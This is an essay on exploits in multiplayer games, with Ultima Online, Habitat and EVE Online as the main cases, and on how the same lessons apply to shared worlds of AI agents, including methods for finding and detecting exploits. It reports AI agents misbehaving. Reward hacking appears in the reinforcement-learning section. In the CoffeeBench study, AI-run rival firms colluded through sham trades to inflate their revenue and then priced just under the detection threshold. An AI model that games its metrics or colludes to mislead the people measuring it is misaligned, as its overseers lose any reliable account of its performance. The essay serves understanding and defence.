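# Lessons from exploits in multiplayer games for open-ended multi-agent AI environments

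## What exploits are, and why shared worlds produce them

An exploit in a multiplayer game is a use of the game's rules or code that gains an advantage the designers did not intend. Players have found exploits since they began sharing game worlds over networks in the 1980s, and the companies that run those worlds have left a long record of how staff noticed exploits, what they changed and how players responded. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now face a similar problem because they place many AI agents together in persistent worlds, some of them commercial games, and those agents can also find unintended uses of the rules.

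### Terms

Whether a behavior is an exploit depends on what the designers intended, not on how surprising it is. In EVE Online, a space game from 2003 whose thousands of players share a single universe, swindling another player is ordinary play. *A New Era* (Hilmar, 2026), written by the chief executive of the studio behind the game, lists scams alongside friendships as part of that universe. Using a server error to copy currency would be an exploit, because the designers meant players to earn their money or take it from each other.

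A degenerate strategy is one so effective that it crowds out the varied play the designers wanted, though it may break no rule. In the 1994 arcade game *Super Street Fighter II Turbo*, the hidden character Akuma throws fireballs from mid-air that most other characters cannot counter well. Tournament organisers commonly ban him so that players have a reason to pick other characters.

The metagame is the mix of strategies a population is using at a given time, together with the choices players make in response to it. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, 60% of players throw rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors, and a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1. Paper then earns an average of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points a game, rock earns 0, and scissors loses 0.4. Players notice and switch to paper, and once paper makes up 60% of throws and the other two 20% each, scissors earns 0.4 instead. The value of a throw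 depends on what everyone else is throwing. A fourth throw that beat the other three would be a degenerate strategy, because players would have no reason to play anything else and the cycle would stop.

A learning agent is an AI system whose behaviour changes with experience, through training or through memory. A program that plays a million games of Go and adjusts itself after each batch learns through training. An agent built on a language model can also learn after training ends, by keeping notes on what worked and reading them before it acts again.

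An open-ended environment, such as EVE Online, is a shared world with no final goal, in which agents keep producing new behaviour and new problems for one another. Designers of such a world want surprises, so they cannot list in advance all the play they would accept, and they often have to judge afterwards whether something was an exploit or a clever idea. Agents may also develop trade that the designers did not plan, and then find ways to cheat at it. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes worlds in which agents need energy to keep operating and can gain resources by productive work. Without any economic instructions, the agents exchanged resources, supported one another for a time and negotiated over access to opportunities.

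### Four kinds of exploit

A code fault lets players do what the rules were meant to prevent. The best-known example is the duplication bug, which lets a player copy items or currency, as players of the online role-playing game Ultima Online did with gold. One common method relies on a server crash. A player hands gold to a friend, who walks into a region run by a different server. That server saves the friend's gold, but the first server crashes before saving the handover. It restarts from an older record in which the player still holds the gold, so both players now have it.

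A profitable loop, by contrast, uses only steps that the rules allow. Suppose a merchant in one town sells iron at 10 coins a bar, any character can hammer a bar into a horseshoe for free, and a merchant in the next town buys horseshoes at 14. Each price looked reasonable to whoever set it, but together they let a player create 4 coins on every round trip. At 50 trips an hour, a single player makes 200 coins, which a developer might never notice, but 5,000 players make a million.

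*ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a survival game, built for AI agents in one persistent world, that allows something close to a loop. When a dungeon monster knocks a character down and the character comes back, the monster's condition can carry over from the earlier fight, so an agent can lose repeatedly and still wear the monster out. The paper does not call this an exploit, but it guards its scoring against it by counting an eventual win over a boss separately from finishing a fresh expedition and leaving the dungeon alive.

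Some legal strategies beat all others, such as playing Akuma in Street Fighter. They involve no bug or suspicious transaction, and strength alone does not make them a problem. In 2017, the poker program Libratus beat champion players with aggressive "overbets", wagers larger than the pot, which were not part of top-level play at the time, and this gave poker a new idea. A strategy becomes a problem when it has no counter and other ways of playing disappear, which a developer can see only by comparing many matches.

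Some advantages exist only for players who act together. If a ranked ladder pays a prize for every win, two players can arrange to meet and take turns losing, so that both collect prizes. Each match on its own looks like an ordinary loss. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "collusion" for cooperation in competitive settings where people do not want it, with markets as the main example. It also warns that groups of agents could develop capabilities or goals that nobody can ascribe to any one member.

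These kinds can overlap (a group can run a duplication bug together), but the division also applies fairly well to AI systems. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their developers, most of them new and told first-hand by the scientists involved. It separates systems that satisfied the letter of a task without solving it from systems that broke the intended constraints of their training environment and did things the developers had thought impossible. Profitable loops fit the first category and code faults fit the second. Shared worlds also add groups, which none of the paper's five categories covers.

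### Why many players find more than testers do

Shared worlds produce exploits partly because so many people play in them. Suppose a fault shows itself by chance in one play session out of a million. If *p* is that chance and *N* is the number of sessions, the probability that somebody runs into the fault is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Fifty testers who play 200 sessions each make 10,000 attempts and have about a 1% chance of seeing it. A hundred thousand players who play 30 sessions each make three million attempts, which raises the chance to about 95%. Good testers and players both do better than this because they look in likely places.

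Software agents can push *N* higher still. Hammond and colleagues point out that anyone who has paid to train an AI system can cheaply run very many copies of it. But the formula overstates the effect of those copies because it assumes independent attempts, and a thousand copies of one model will tend to try and overlook the same things more than a thousand people would.

Players also benefit from the exploits they find. A tester who discovers the horseshoe loop reports it and moves on, but a player gets rich from it and so has reason to repeat it, refine it and look for others. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, builds this incentive into the agent's training. Behaviour that earned reward becomes more likely, whether or not the designer would have approved of it.

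The result is often reward hacking, which means earning the specified reward in a way that defeats its purpose. In an example from Dharna and colleagues, a household robot's owner wants everything put back where it belongs, but the reward measures visible clutter, so the robot may learn to push things under tables and into the wrong cupboards. Their collected cases include a video-game agent that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to feign success. A game player who farms a loop usually knows that the designers would object, but a trained agent may not represent the designers' wishes at all, because its training conveys them only through the reward.

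Players also share their discoveries in forum posts and videos, and soon thousands of people who could never have found a trick are using it. Agents can pool what they learn too. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, put four agents into a sandboxed Minecraft world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The agents coordinated through in-game chat and a shared memory. They wrote 2,783 programs, died 605 times and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. Their task was not to find exploits, but a memory that stores one agent's solution for the other three would store an exploit just as well. Sharing also narrows the search, since players who all copy the best known trick have stopped trying others.

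The last reason applies only in worlds with more than one player. When opponents change what they do, strategies that were useless become worth trying. AI researchers use this effect in self-play, a training method in which an agent plays against copies of itself, so that each improvement also produces a stronger opponent. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned this way without studying human games. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver, who worked on the program, says it constantly tried new strategies and kept what worked against its current self. Over 40 days of training, it rediscovered the corner openings that human players had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them for openings of its own, which professionals now study.

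In Go, which has few rules, competition leads players to new ideas, and these are welcome. In a richer simulated world, the same pressure also leads agents to exploit faults in the simulation. In an OpenAI experiment with simulated hide-and-seek, the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes only after the hiders had learned to lock away the ramps. Someone testing the seekers against hiders that never changed could have missed the box-riding. Hammond and colleagues made the same criticism of AI testing in general in February 2025. They wrote that developers build and test their systems in isolation, although the systems will soon be interacting, and that systems that adapt to one another can produce feedback loops that no test of a single system would show.

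### EVE Online as a research environment

These questions will soon matter in a world built for people. On 6 May 2026 CCP Games, the studio behind EVE Online, announced that it had become independent of its owner, Pearl Abyss, and was now called Fenris Creations. In the same release, the studio announced a research partnership with Google DeepMind and a minority investment from Google (Fenris Creations, 2026). The work starts on an offline version of the game on a local server. Hilmar assured players that it has no connection to Tranquility, the server they play on.

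Google DeepMind's side of the plan followed on 21 August. Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, name four abilities that they want to study in EVE:

- continual learning, which means picking up new skills without losing old ones while the world changes
- memory over periods far longer than a present-day model can hold in its working text
- planning over weeks, months or even years
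- dealing with many other agents through cooperation, competition, negotiation and trade

They do not mention exploits. Still, finding a weakness in a market and profiting from it for months takes all four abilities, so agents that met the stated aims would also be well equipped to exploit the game. The offline copy limits the harm they could do. It may also limit what researchers learn, because it lacks EVE's players, who create much of the pressure that reveals exploits.

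The next stage is EVE Frontier, a separate survival game set in the same fictional universe, where Moufarek and Bolton want to study how people and agents can coexist. Players can program structures in Frontier called "Smart Assemblies", and the game's architecture is open to extension, so the rules of the world can change. This makes it harder to check for exploits, because a search covers only the rules in force at the time, and a player's new program may interact badly with older ones that were harmless until then. Google DeepMind would consider bringing agents into the live EVE Online, or into the shooter EVE Vanguard, only once the agents' capabilities are mature.

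Neither company appears to have published results from the offline work by early December 2026, and the second stage has become less certain. Fenris laid off part of the Frontier team in the autumn. A few weeks later it widened the cuts, as Kerr (2026) reported on 30 November in *Eve Online developer Fenris is cutting jobs across Reykjavík and London*. The cuts fall mainly on Frontier and Vanguard, according to a community manager cited in *Fenris Creations and Quantic Dream lay off staff amidst holiday season* (Kaser, 2026). The studio still plans to move Frontier into open beta and then to a full launch in 2027.

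Developers of shared worlds, whether for players or for agents, deal with exploits in roughly the same order. They search for exploits before release. After release, they detect the ones they missed, mostly through telemetry, the logged record of actions, trades, positions and results. They contain the damage while they look for the cause, for instance by halting trade. Then they patch the exploit by changing the code, the rules or the rewards. Finally, they measure what happens next, because some players or agents will respond to the patch by moving to another unintended strategy, and the search has to begin again.

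## Searching for exploits before release

Designers can do much of the search for exploits on paper, before anyone plays. They first list every way that value enters the world, changes form and leaves it, and look for chains of steps that return more than they consume. Next, they check which rewards depend on a number that players can change. Testing with agents and people comes last because it is more expensive than working in a spreadsheet.

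### Listing where value comes from and where it goes

A rule that creates currency or goods is a faucet, and a rule that destroys them is a sink. *The In-game Economics of Ultima Online* (Simpson, 1999) mapped both for the game's developer, Origin. Gold entered the world when players killed monsters that carried it or sold goods to shopkeepers run by the game. It left when players bought from those shopkeepers, especially house deeds, and later when they paid rent for vendors, the automated stalls that sold goods while their owners were offline. Items disappeared when they wore out or lay on the ground too long, and novice craftsmen sometimes ruined their materials.

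Some rules belong on the list as both a sink and a faucet. When a shopkeeper buys a sword and destroys it, the sale is a sink for items, because the sword leaves the world, and a faucet for money, because new gold enters. The list should also mark goods that have only one source, since players can corner the market in them. In Ultima Online, every spell consumed magical reagents that only shopkeepers sold, and a group of players bought up every shop's stock.

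Each entry needs a rate, a limit on how often a player can use it, and a note of what sets the price. In a world built for learning agents, the list also has to include reward and anything an agent can turn into reward, such as energy or computing time.

### Searching for profitable loops

Suppose 100 gold buys 10 ore, a furnace turns 10 ore into 5 ingots, a smith makes 5 ingots into a helm, and a shop buys the helm for 104 gold. Each lap of this loop multiplies the player's money by 1.04. A player who reinvests everything for 50 laps turns 10,000 gold into about 71,000 (1.04<sup>50</sup> is about 7.1).

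A designer might spot this loop by eye, but Ultima Online had 507 types of object, and the number of possible chains grows far faster than the number of objects. Software can search them all by treating each good or currency as a point and each conversion as an arrow with a rate. The gain from a chain is the product of its rates. Standard route-finding algorithms add up distances instead of multiplying them, so the designer gives each arrow a weight of minus the logarithm of its rate. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and the total for the helm loop comes out below zero:

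| Step | Rate | Minus the natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gold to ore | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| Ore to ingots | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Ingots to helm | 0.2 | 1.609 |
| Helm to gold | 104 | −4.644 |
| Whole lap | 1.04 | −0.039 |

The same holds for any loop. If the product of the rates is above 1, its logarithm is positive, so the sum of the weights is negative. Such a loop is called a negative cycle, and the Bellman–Ford algorithm finds one if it exists. The algorithm starts every point at a distance of 0 and repeatedly passes over all the arrows, lowering a point's distance whenever an arrow gives a shorter route. With *n* points and no negative cycle, the distances settle within *n* − 1 passes. If another pass lowers any distance, the economy contains a profitable loop. For 507 objects and 5,000 conversions, a computer can make the roughly 2.5 million comparisons in a moment.

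A single arrow can't represent a recipe with several inputs, such as a sword that needs both iron and leather. The designer then needs linear programming to look for any combination of recipes whose outputs cover all their inputs with something left over. If a step can fail, its rate has to include the chance of success.

Limits on quantity determine how much harm a loop can do. Shopkeepers in Ultima Online sold cotton and wood cheaply so that new characters could practise a craft, then bought the finished goods back at a premium. They paid from their own cash and went broke. When players complained that nobody would buy their shirts, the designers let shopkeepers create gold but capped their purchases at, say, 10 items an hour. Under that cap, the helm loop would earn a player 40 gold an hour from each shop, however rich the player already was.

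Habitat, a graphical world that Lucasfilm built in the 1980s for the Commodore 64, had a loop with no such cap. *The Lessons of Lucasfilm's Habitat* (Morningstar and Farmer, 1991), written by two of its makers, describes what happened during a test of the game. New players had 2,000 tokens in the bank and received 100 more each day they logged in. Machines called Vendroids sold goods, and pawn machines bought them back, normally at a discount. The designers gave each Vendroid its own prices to make shopping around worthwhile. By mistake, they had one Vendroid sell dolls for 75 tokens when the pawn machine paid 100, and another, across town, sell crystal balls for 18,000 when the pawn machine paid 30,000.

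A few players spent hours carrying dolls to the pawn machine until they could afford a crystal ball. If a player could carry all the dolls they could afford, eight trips would turn 2,000 tokens into more than 18,000. After that, each crystal ball brought a profit of 12,000 tokens. The Vendroids created their goods from nothing, so they never sold out. Farmer wrote in *Habitat Anecdotes* (1988) that at least three players ended with between 100,000 and 500,000 tokens, and the money supply grew fivefold overnight.

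The staff learned of it from a daily database report and assumed that the software had a bug. They wrote to the two richest players, who replied that they had got the money "fair and square" and would not say how. After some pleading the players explained, and the staff corrected the prices. A program that compared every Vendroid price with every pawn price would have found both gaps before the test began. The program would have had to read the prices on each machine, because a single list price for dolls would have hidden the gap.

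### Rewards that depend on a number players can change

A loop search assumes the rates in the design are fixed, but players can sometimes change them. In 2012, EVE Online's Inferno update gave players loyalty points for destroying enemy ships in faction warfare, a standing conflict between the game's empires. Players could exchange the points for goods and sell the goods for ISK, the game's main currency. CCP's *The FW Exploit 2012* (2012) explains that the number of points depended on the average market price of the ship and its contents, which the studio calculated from past sales.

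CCP awarded one point for every 10,000 ISK of value destroyed and assumed that a point was worth about 1,000 ISK. A player who blew up their own goods should therefore have recovered only a tenth of their value. Let *c* be what an item really costs and *P* its average price in CCP's records. Destroying the item earns *P*/10,000 points, worth *P*/10 ISK, so the player profits whenever *P* is more than 10*c*. This tenfold margin protects the game only if nobody can push *P* that high.

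A player can easily raise the average price of an item that hardly anyone trades. Suppose eight copies of an obscure implant sell in three months at 1 million ISK each. The player then buys eight more from their own second character at 1 billion each, which raises the average to about 500 million. The player keeps the money, apart from fees. Each implant still costs about 1 million to obtain, but destroying it now earns about 50,000 points, worth 50 million ISK.

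A group of players from the Goonswarm alliance did much the same. Aryth (2012), one of the group, writes in *Goons 4x4ing through the Sandbox* that they began planning when CCP published its formula before release. They built a spreadsheet that split the new system into its parts and checked each one for leaks. They could not test much of their theory on the test server, so they waited for the update, then enrolled characters on both sides of the war and had them destroy each other's cargo ships.

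Their first version relied on a bug and needed no false price. The game paid for cargo that survived an explosion as well as for cargo that did not. CCP valued a datacore, an item used in research, at 317,000 ISK. The group could buy one from a faction's store for 25 loyalty points and some ISK, and blowing it up returned 63.5 points. CCP's fix halved the return and made the loop unprofitable. The group then worked out that CCP's average price covered about three months of sales, and drove up the price of an almost worthless item by trading it among themselves. By Aryth's figures, the cost of a loyalty point fell from 1,390 ISK in the first version to 81 in the second.

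On 21 June 2012, the day Aryth's account appeared, CCP Navigator's *Recent exploit discovered with Factional Warfare Loyalty Points* (2012) announced that the studio had adjusted the average prices of some items. According to CCP, five players had used the exploit for about two weeks before reporting it. The studio took back their gains and returned the ISK they had put in. Prima Games reported a total of 5 trillion ISK, which CCP had not verified.

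CCP could have found the scheme by running the loop search with each rate set to the best value a player could cause. The implant loop loses nine-tenths of the money on every lap at true prices, but it multiplies the money by 50 when the average price is 500 times the true price.

The same check applies to any number a player supplies. Morningstar and Farmer had a rule that Habitat's central computer should never rely on what a player's computer reported. They broke it for a few features where cheating seemed harmless, and players altered their copies of the program to cheat there. For learning agents, the equivalent is a score that the environment calculates from a file, message or vote that the agent itself can produce.

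Designers can also make the manipulation expensive. Ultima Online at first charged rent for vendors according to the raw materials in their stock. Nobody could rob a vendor, so players used vendors to store goods, setting prices that no customer would pay. The designers then tied the rent to the asking price, which made this storage expensive.

### Setting agents to break the design

Lists and formulas cover the rules as the designer understands them, but the code may do something else. Agents can test the code by playing the game. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (Maniar and Banatt, 2026) describes Buddy, a tester built at Riot Games from commercially available language models without further training. The model receives the game's state as structured text and acts through commands such as walking to a place or buying an item. It can file a report whenever the game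 behaves unexpectedly.

To measure how well this works, Maniar and Banatt prepared 48 sets of quests in a role-playing game that was unpublished, so the models could not have read about it. Each set had a clean version and a version with one planted bug. The agents playing the game could not see its code. A separate model, which had the code and the answer key, judged their reports. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, each found 31 of the 48 planted bugs. Astra also found 11 bugs that nobody had planted, and the judge accepted 98.5% of Astra's reports.

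This is a good result for broken quests, but it may not carry over to exploits. Most of the planted bugs hindered the player, for example by putting a quest item out of reach, and the agents' task was to finish the quest. Such an agent has little reason to report a shop that pays too much. Different instructions might help. Maniar and Banatt found that a short description of a player's character led the agents along very different routes, and one of the characters they suggest is a trader who wants as much gold as possible.

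They also had a model turn successful runs into scripts that repeat the steps without a language model. One script finished the whole game in 7.6 minutes. A developer could keep a script like this for every known exploit and run it on each new version. A script that stopped earning money would show that the old route no longer worked, though a small variation on it might.

Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues at Electronic Arts used reinforcement learning to test the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26 (*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, 2026). They trained an attacker, which had the same controls as a human player, to score against the goalkeeper. They let the attacker act only on every fifth frame and smoothed its stick movements so that it could not rely on superhuman reactions.

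An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent settles on whichever trick brings the most reward. When Fuchs and colleagues trained 20 agents separately, nine learned one kind of shot and the other eleven learned another. The developers would have had to fix both before this kind of search could find anything new. Fuchs and colleagues therefore trained agents one after another and changed the reward each time. A new agent received no reward for a goal if an earlier agent had scored with the same type of shot from within 2 metres of the same spot.

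Ten agents took 14 hours to train on a single computer, and 30 took 48 hours. Six of the strategies they found matched exploits that human testers had discovered in hours of manual play. New strategies became rarer as the search went on, and only three of the last 11 agents in the longer run scored often enough to count. It is also hard to define in advance what counts as a different strategy. Some agents learned to score without shooting, and the researchers' software missed these goals at first because it recorded a strategy only when an agent took a shot.

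People still have to decide which strategies are exploits and which are good hockey, and they have to check the fixes by hand. Two searches with different random starting points found partly different strategies, so failing to find an exploit in a second search does not prove that the developers have removed it.

Agents that pursue goals or quests also tend to avoid places where there is nothing to gain, even though those places can contain faults. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes several ways to widen the search. Testing agents rewarded for novelty reached more of a complex 3D level than earlier methods had. Wuji, a 2019 system, combined that kind of exploration with progress through the game. In trials that included two commercial combat games, it found three new bugs that the developers confirmed. Another system used two cooperating agents and covered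 more of a 3D game than a single agent did. A pair of agents could also find exploits that require two characters, like the one in EVE, where one character had to destroy the other's ship.

### Looking for strategies that are too strong

Degenerate strategies need another kind of test. One approach is to have agents play under many versions of the rules and keep the fairest version. In *RuleSmith* (2026), language models play the two unequal sides of a small strategy game, Empire and Nomads, while software adjusts the numbers in the rules to minimize the score |*w*<sub>E</sub> − 0.5| + |*w*<sub>N</sub> − 0.5| + 0.5*w*<sub>D</sub>. Here *w*<sub>E</sub> and *w*<sub>N</sub> are the shares of games won by the Empire and the Nomads, and *w*<sub>D</sub> is the share that end in a draw. If the Empire wins 70%, the Nomads win 20% and 10% are draws, the score is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.55. A perfect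 score is 0, but a game in which each side has only one strategy worth playing, and wins half the time with it, would also score 0.

Jaffe, Miller and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluating Competitive Game Balance with Restricted Play*, proposed a way to test strategies directly. They take two computer players, restrict what one may do, and measure how often it still wins. A card is nearly useless if a player who may never use it does almost as well as before. If a player who must always use one attack still wins half the time against an opponent who knows this, the player's other options hardly matter.

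Jaffe and colleagues tried the method on a card game that teaches fractions, in which each player holds a red, a green and a blue monster. In an early version, a player who never used green won 13.5% of games against an opponent who knew this and played perfectly against it. Players who never used red or blue won less than 8%. Giving up green lowered a player's chances least, which showed that green was too weak, and the designers could change the other cards before anybody had played a match. A computer can calculate perfect play in a game this small, but in a larger game it has to search for good moves, and if the search misses a counter, a healthy strategy can look degenerate. The designers also have to think of each restriction themselves.

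A developer can search for exploits without a list of restrictions by training an exploiter agent. The developer freezes a trained agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, and trains a new agent only to beat it. This is easier than ordinary multiplayer learning because the opponent no longer adapts. The policy's exploitability is the amount that the best possible opponent could gain. For a policy *π* in a symmetric game, this is the largest value of *J*(*π*′, *π*) − *J*(*π*, *π*) over all possible opponents *π*′, where *J*(*a*, *b*) is the average payoff to *a* when it plays against *b*. In rock-paper-scissors, the rock-heavy mix described earlier has an exploitability of 0.4, while a policy that plays each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

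In small games, a computer can find the best opponent exactly. *NashPG* (2025) does this where possible, and in larger games it trains a new exploiter for 10,000 updates instead. A trained exploiter's gain is only a lower bound, as *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) points out, because a better exploiter might have gained more. *Mean-Field Diffuser* prepared three exploiters by different methods, gave each 50,000 practice runs and used the best one's result.

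The method can show whether training makes an agent harder to exploit. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), researchers trained exploiters against successive versions of Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The exploiters gained about 1.0 units a round against a version with 10,000 steps of training, but only about 0.25 against more advanced versions. This improvement may not hold against other kinds of exploiter.

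Results were worse in fighting games. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents by six methods and then trained exploiters against the best agent from each. The exploiters won 88% to 100% of their matches on average. People could also beat the agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as guarding and then kicking low at the right moment.

One of the six methods was league training, which DeepMind developed for AlphaStar, the program that reached Grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. In a league, the main agents train against themselves, every earlier agent, and exploiters, some of which look for weaknesses in the main agents and others in the whole league. In Ding's tests, league training produced some of the strongest agents, but exploiters still beat them in 94% of matches. Ding used one server with eight graphics processors, so a larger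 league might have produced agents that were harder to exploit. A larger league wouldn't guarantee this, though, since researchers have found new exploits even against strong Go programs that had trained to resist earlier ones.

An exploiter's victory can mean either that the frozen agent plays badly or that the game has a degenerate strategy. The developer can tell which by letting the beaten agent train again. If it learns a counter, the agent was at fault, but if the same trick keeps winning after long retraining, the rules are probably at fault.

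### What the searches missed in Ultima Online

Before release, the designers of Ultima Online tried to make inflation impossible by giving the world a fixed stock of raw resources, because inflation had spoiled many similar worlds. Making a sword took metal from the stock, and when the sword broke, the metal went back. New monsters and their treasure drew on the same stock, so the total could never grow.

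Players kept what they made, and one character had more than 10,000 identical shirts in his house. Resources piled up in houses and bank boxes until too few were left to create monsters. The world became dull, and players complained. The designers added more resources, but players stored those as well.

A simple model shows why adding resources did not help. Suppose the stock starts with 1 million units, players take out 50,000 a week, and 1% of what they hold wears out and returns to the stock each week. Returns would match withdrawals only when players held 5 million units, five times the total, so the stock runs out after about 22 weeks. Doubling the total to 2 million only delays this to about week 51. With 1 million units, the economy lasts only if at least 5% of players' goods return each week, but players hated rules that took their things away.

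The duplication bug flooded the early worlds with copied gold, so it is hard to say how the design would have done without it. One designer told Simpson that counterfeiting had "destroyed the 'experiment'". Still, the searches described above would probably not have caught the hoarding, which could make the economy fail without a profitable loop and without breaking the rule that the total must stay fixed. A tester rewarded for gold would have had no reason to fill a house with shirts. Players made clothes that nobody wanted because tailoring improved their characters' skill, and many ran programs that repeated the work for them.

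A simulation could have revealed the problem if it had used the right rate of hoarding, but the designers did not know that rate. Morningstar and Farmer had made a similar mistake in Habitat. They spent weeks building a treasure hunt they expected to last for days, and one player finished it in about eight hours, before many others had started. They concluded that designers should give up detailed central planning and watch what people do instead.

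Ultima Online's designers eventually stopped tying the supply of new resources to the removal of old goods. New resources appeared from nothing at a roughly constant rate, and worn-out goods vanished. The world therefore no longer ran out of monsters, but players' hoards kept growing and took up more and more server space.

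## Detecting exploits in the accounts of a game economy

Once a game world is open to players, its developer can look for exploits in the telemetry. The money supply is a good place to start because the rules fix how currency may enter and leave the world. If the amount of currency in the world does not match the logged entries and exits, there is a fault somewhere, even if no player has reported one.

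### Checking that the money adds up

The developer predicts how much currency the world should hold at a given moment by taking the last count, adding everything the faucets have created since, and subtracting everything the sinks have destroyed. The developer then compares this prediction with a fresh count of all the currency in the world at that moment. Suppose a game held 50.0 million gold on Monday. By Tuesday, according to the logs, monsters and shopkeepers have paid out 4.0 million, and fees and repairs have destroyed 3.5 million. The prediction is 50.0 + 4.0 − 3.5 = 50.5 million. If the count comes to 51.3 million, then 0.8 million gold has no recorded source.

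An equation like this is an invariant, meaning it must always hold if the rules work. It omits trade between players because trade only moves gold around. A surplus suggests a duplication bug or an unlogged faucet, and a shortfall suggests an unlogged sink or an incomplete count.

A count of a game's currency has to cover every place where the currency can be held. SpaceMolt is an online space game whose players are AI agents. SpaceMolt's *We Built an Economy in Six Days* (2026) reports a total of 179.9 million credits across wallets, storage and escrow (money the exchange holds against open orders). A count that left out escrow would be too low whenever agents placed many buy orders.

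Developers also need to run the check on goods. In May 2026, an attacker in Prosperous Universe, an online game about space trade, created fuel from nothing and sold it to a market maker, an automated buyer that can create money. The sales added about 10 billion in new currency, according to *Under Attack*, a developer's account of that week (Michi, 2026). If the game logged the market maker's payments as a faucet, its currency accounts balanced throughout, and only a count of fuel would have exposed the fault.

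Michi found the first of two bugs by chance, while investigating a player with more than ten accounts, one of which had a ship carrying an impossible amount of fuel. The money supply later rose less than the staff had expected, because they had deleted the attacker's accounts and the money in them. Staff who delete an account should log its balance as a sink. Otherwise the next count will come up short, and the shortfall could hide copying elsewhere.

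Two errors can also cancel out, as when players copy 0.8 million gold and an unlogged fee destroys the same amount. Developers can guard against this by checking that the change in each account's balance equals its logged receipts minus its logged payments. They should also check that money reaches the right owner. Until a June release by SpaceMolt (2026), a member who cancelled a faction's buy orders in bulk personally received the escrowed credits, which belonged to the faction's treasury. The total number of credits never changed, so a developer could have found this fault only by comparing each refund with the account that had paid the deposit.

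### Tracing copied items in Ultima Online

A developer can infer from a surplus of items that copies exist, but not which items are copies or who owns them. Tim Cotten, who worked on Ultima Online in the 2000s, found a way to trace them. According to PC Gamer, he first saw duplication as a player in 1997, when two strangers ran back and forth over a slow patch of the map and ended up with two copies of one chest.

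The slow patch was a border between two servers. When a character crossed it, the old server sent a copy of the character to the new server and then destroyed its own copy, according to Cotten's post as quoted in Ultima Codex's *Tim Cotten on The Time the “Ultima Online” Team Burned Down Dupers’*. The two players dropped the chest and picked it up while both were crossing, so each server kept a copy of the chest.

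After joining the team, Cotten added a hidden registry of hashes for the game's rarest items. A hash is a short code that software computes from data. In such a registry, each genuine item has its own code, and a bug that duplicates an item also copies its code, so two items with the same code cannot both be genuine. The registry had to cover every server because the two copies could be on different ones. Cotten compared it to a dye that only the developers could see. The team let it run for a few weeks before acting.

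By then the team could see that copies had spread to a large part of the player base, mostly through sales to people who did not know the items were copies. They also found the suppliers, who had houses full of copied items and automated vendors selling them. Several groups, not necessarily working together, did this on different servers. These groups sold the copies for gold and then sold the gold for real money.

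Cotten wanted to delete every copy, but management and customer service refused because hundreds or thousands of players on each server would have lost things they had paid for. Customer service also asked how many copied items a player could own before the team banned them, but no number could separate dealers from collectors who had bought copies by mistake. In GameBanshee's *Ultima Online Five on Friday Q&A*, a player who had unknowingly spent a lot of money on copied sandals asks how to avoid it next time. Jeremy Dalberg, of the publisher EA, replies that there is no easy way to catalogue the game's thousands of items and suggests asking other players.

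The team therefore punished only the people who copied items systematically. It banned them just before the servers came back from maintenance, so they had no time to move their goods. Cotten and a colleague then went from house to house with a script that deleted each one and its contents and left burning rubble around a straw "Effigy of a Traitor". They destroyed dozens of houses, and senior management told them never to do it again.

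A registry like this works for rare items, which a developer can mark one by one, but it works badly for gold because players constantly merge and split their piles, so a copied coin soon can't be told apart from the rest.

### Exploits that leave the accounts balanced

Profitable loops pass the accounting check. In the helm loop described earlier, a player pays 100 gold for ore, which is a logged sink, and receives 104 for the helm, which is a logged faucet. The predicted and counted totals therefore both rise by 4 gold. The price gaps in Habitat would also have left the accounts balanced.

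Players can also avoid a sink while the accounts still balance. SpaceMolt charges a fee for listing goods on its exchange, but agents could reduce the fee by listing an item at a low price and then raising the price. At a rate of 1%, an agent would pay 100 credits to list an item at 10,000, but only 1 credit to list it at 100 and then reprice it at 10,000. The unpaid 99 credits stayed in the agent's wallet, so no count of credits could have revealed the exploit. A developer would have had to notice that fees were falling as a share of the value listed. In March, SpaceMolt (2026) began charging 1% on price increases.

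Two agents can inflate a score by trading with each other. In *CoffeeBench*, Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run six firms in a simulated coffee trade. They told the two competing roasters to reach $20,000 of revenue in 30 days or lose their jobs. When GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters, the pair arranged sham sales in all three runs. In one run, each sold the other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, so each booked $30,000 of revenue. Every kilogram and dollar was accounted for, but revenue can grow without limit if agents keep trading the same goods back and forth.

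Sugiura and colleagues detected these trades by looking for pairs of firms that sold to each other at more than 1.5 times the highest price a consumer would pay. In another test, where the target was profit, the simulation valued leftover stock at market prices to remove the gain from such trades. But agents that know a threshold can stay just below it, and in one pairing the agents then sold coffee to each other at the highest price the valuation would accept.

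### Income, wealth and prices

Many exploits can leave the accounts balanced, so developers also need to watch how quickly players earn, who becomes rich and what things cost, though each of these signals can have an innocent cause.

| Signal | What it can catch | What else can trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| High income per hour from one source | Profitable loops; rewards that pay too much | New content; unusually good players; counting errors |
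| Extreme or sudden wealth | Copied currency; loops; one account collecting for a group | An early start; a rare success; a gift |
| Sudden price change | Copied goods, which push a price down; copied currency, which pushes prices up | Updates that change demand; overproduction; speculation |

Developers should track income from each source, both the average per player and the total. The horseshoe loop described earlier might earn each player less than an ordinary dungeon pays, but if thousands of players used it, the total income from horseshoes would jump. Developers also need to define income carefully. Until SpaceMolt (2026) corrected its statistics in July, placing or cancelling an order changed an agent's recorded earnings and spending, so an agent that repeatedly placed and cancelled orders could have looked like a top trader.

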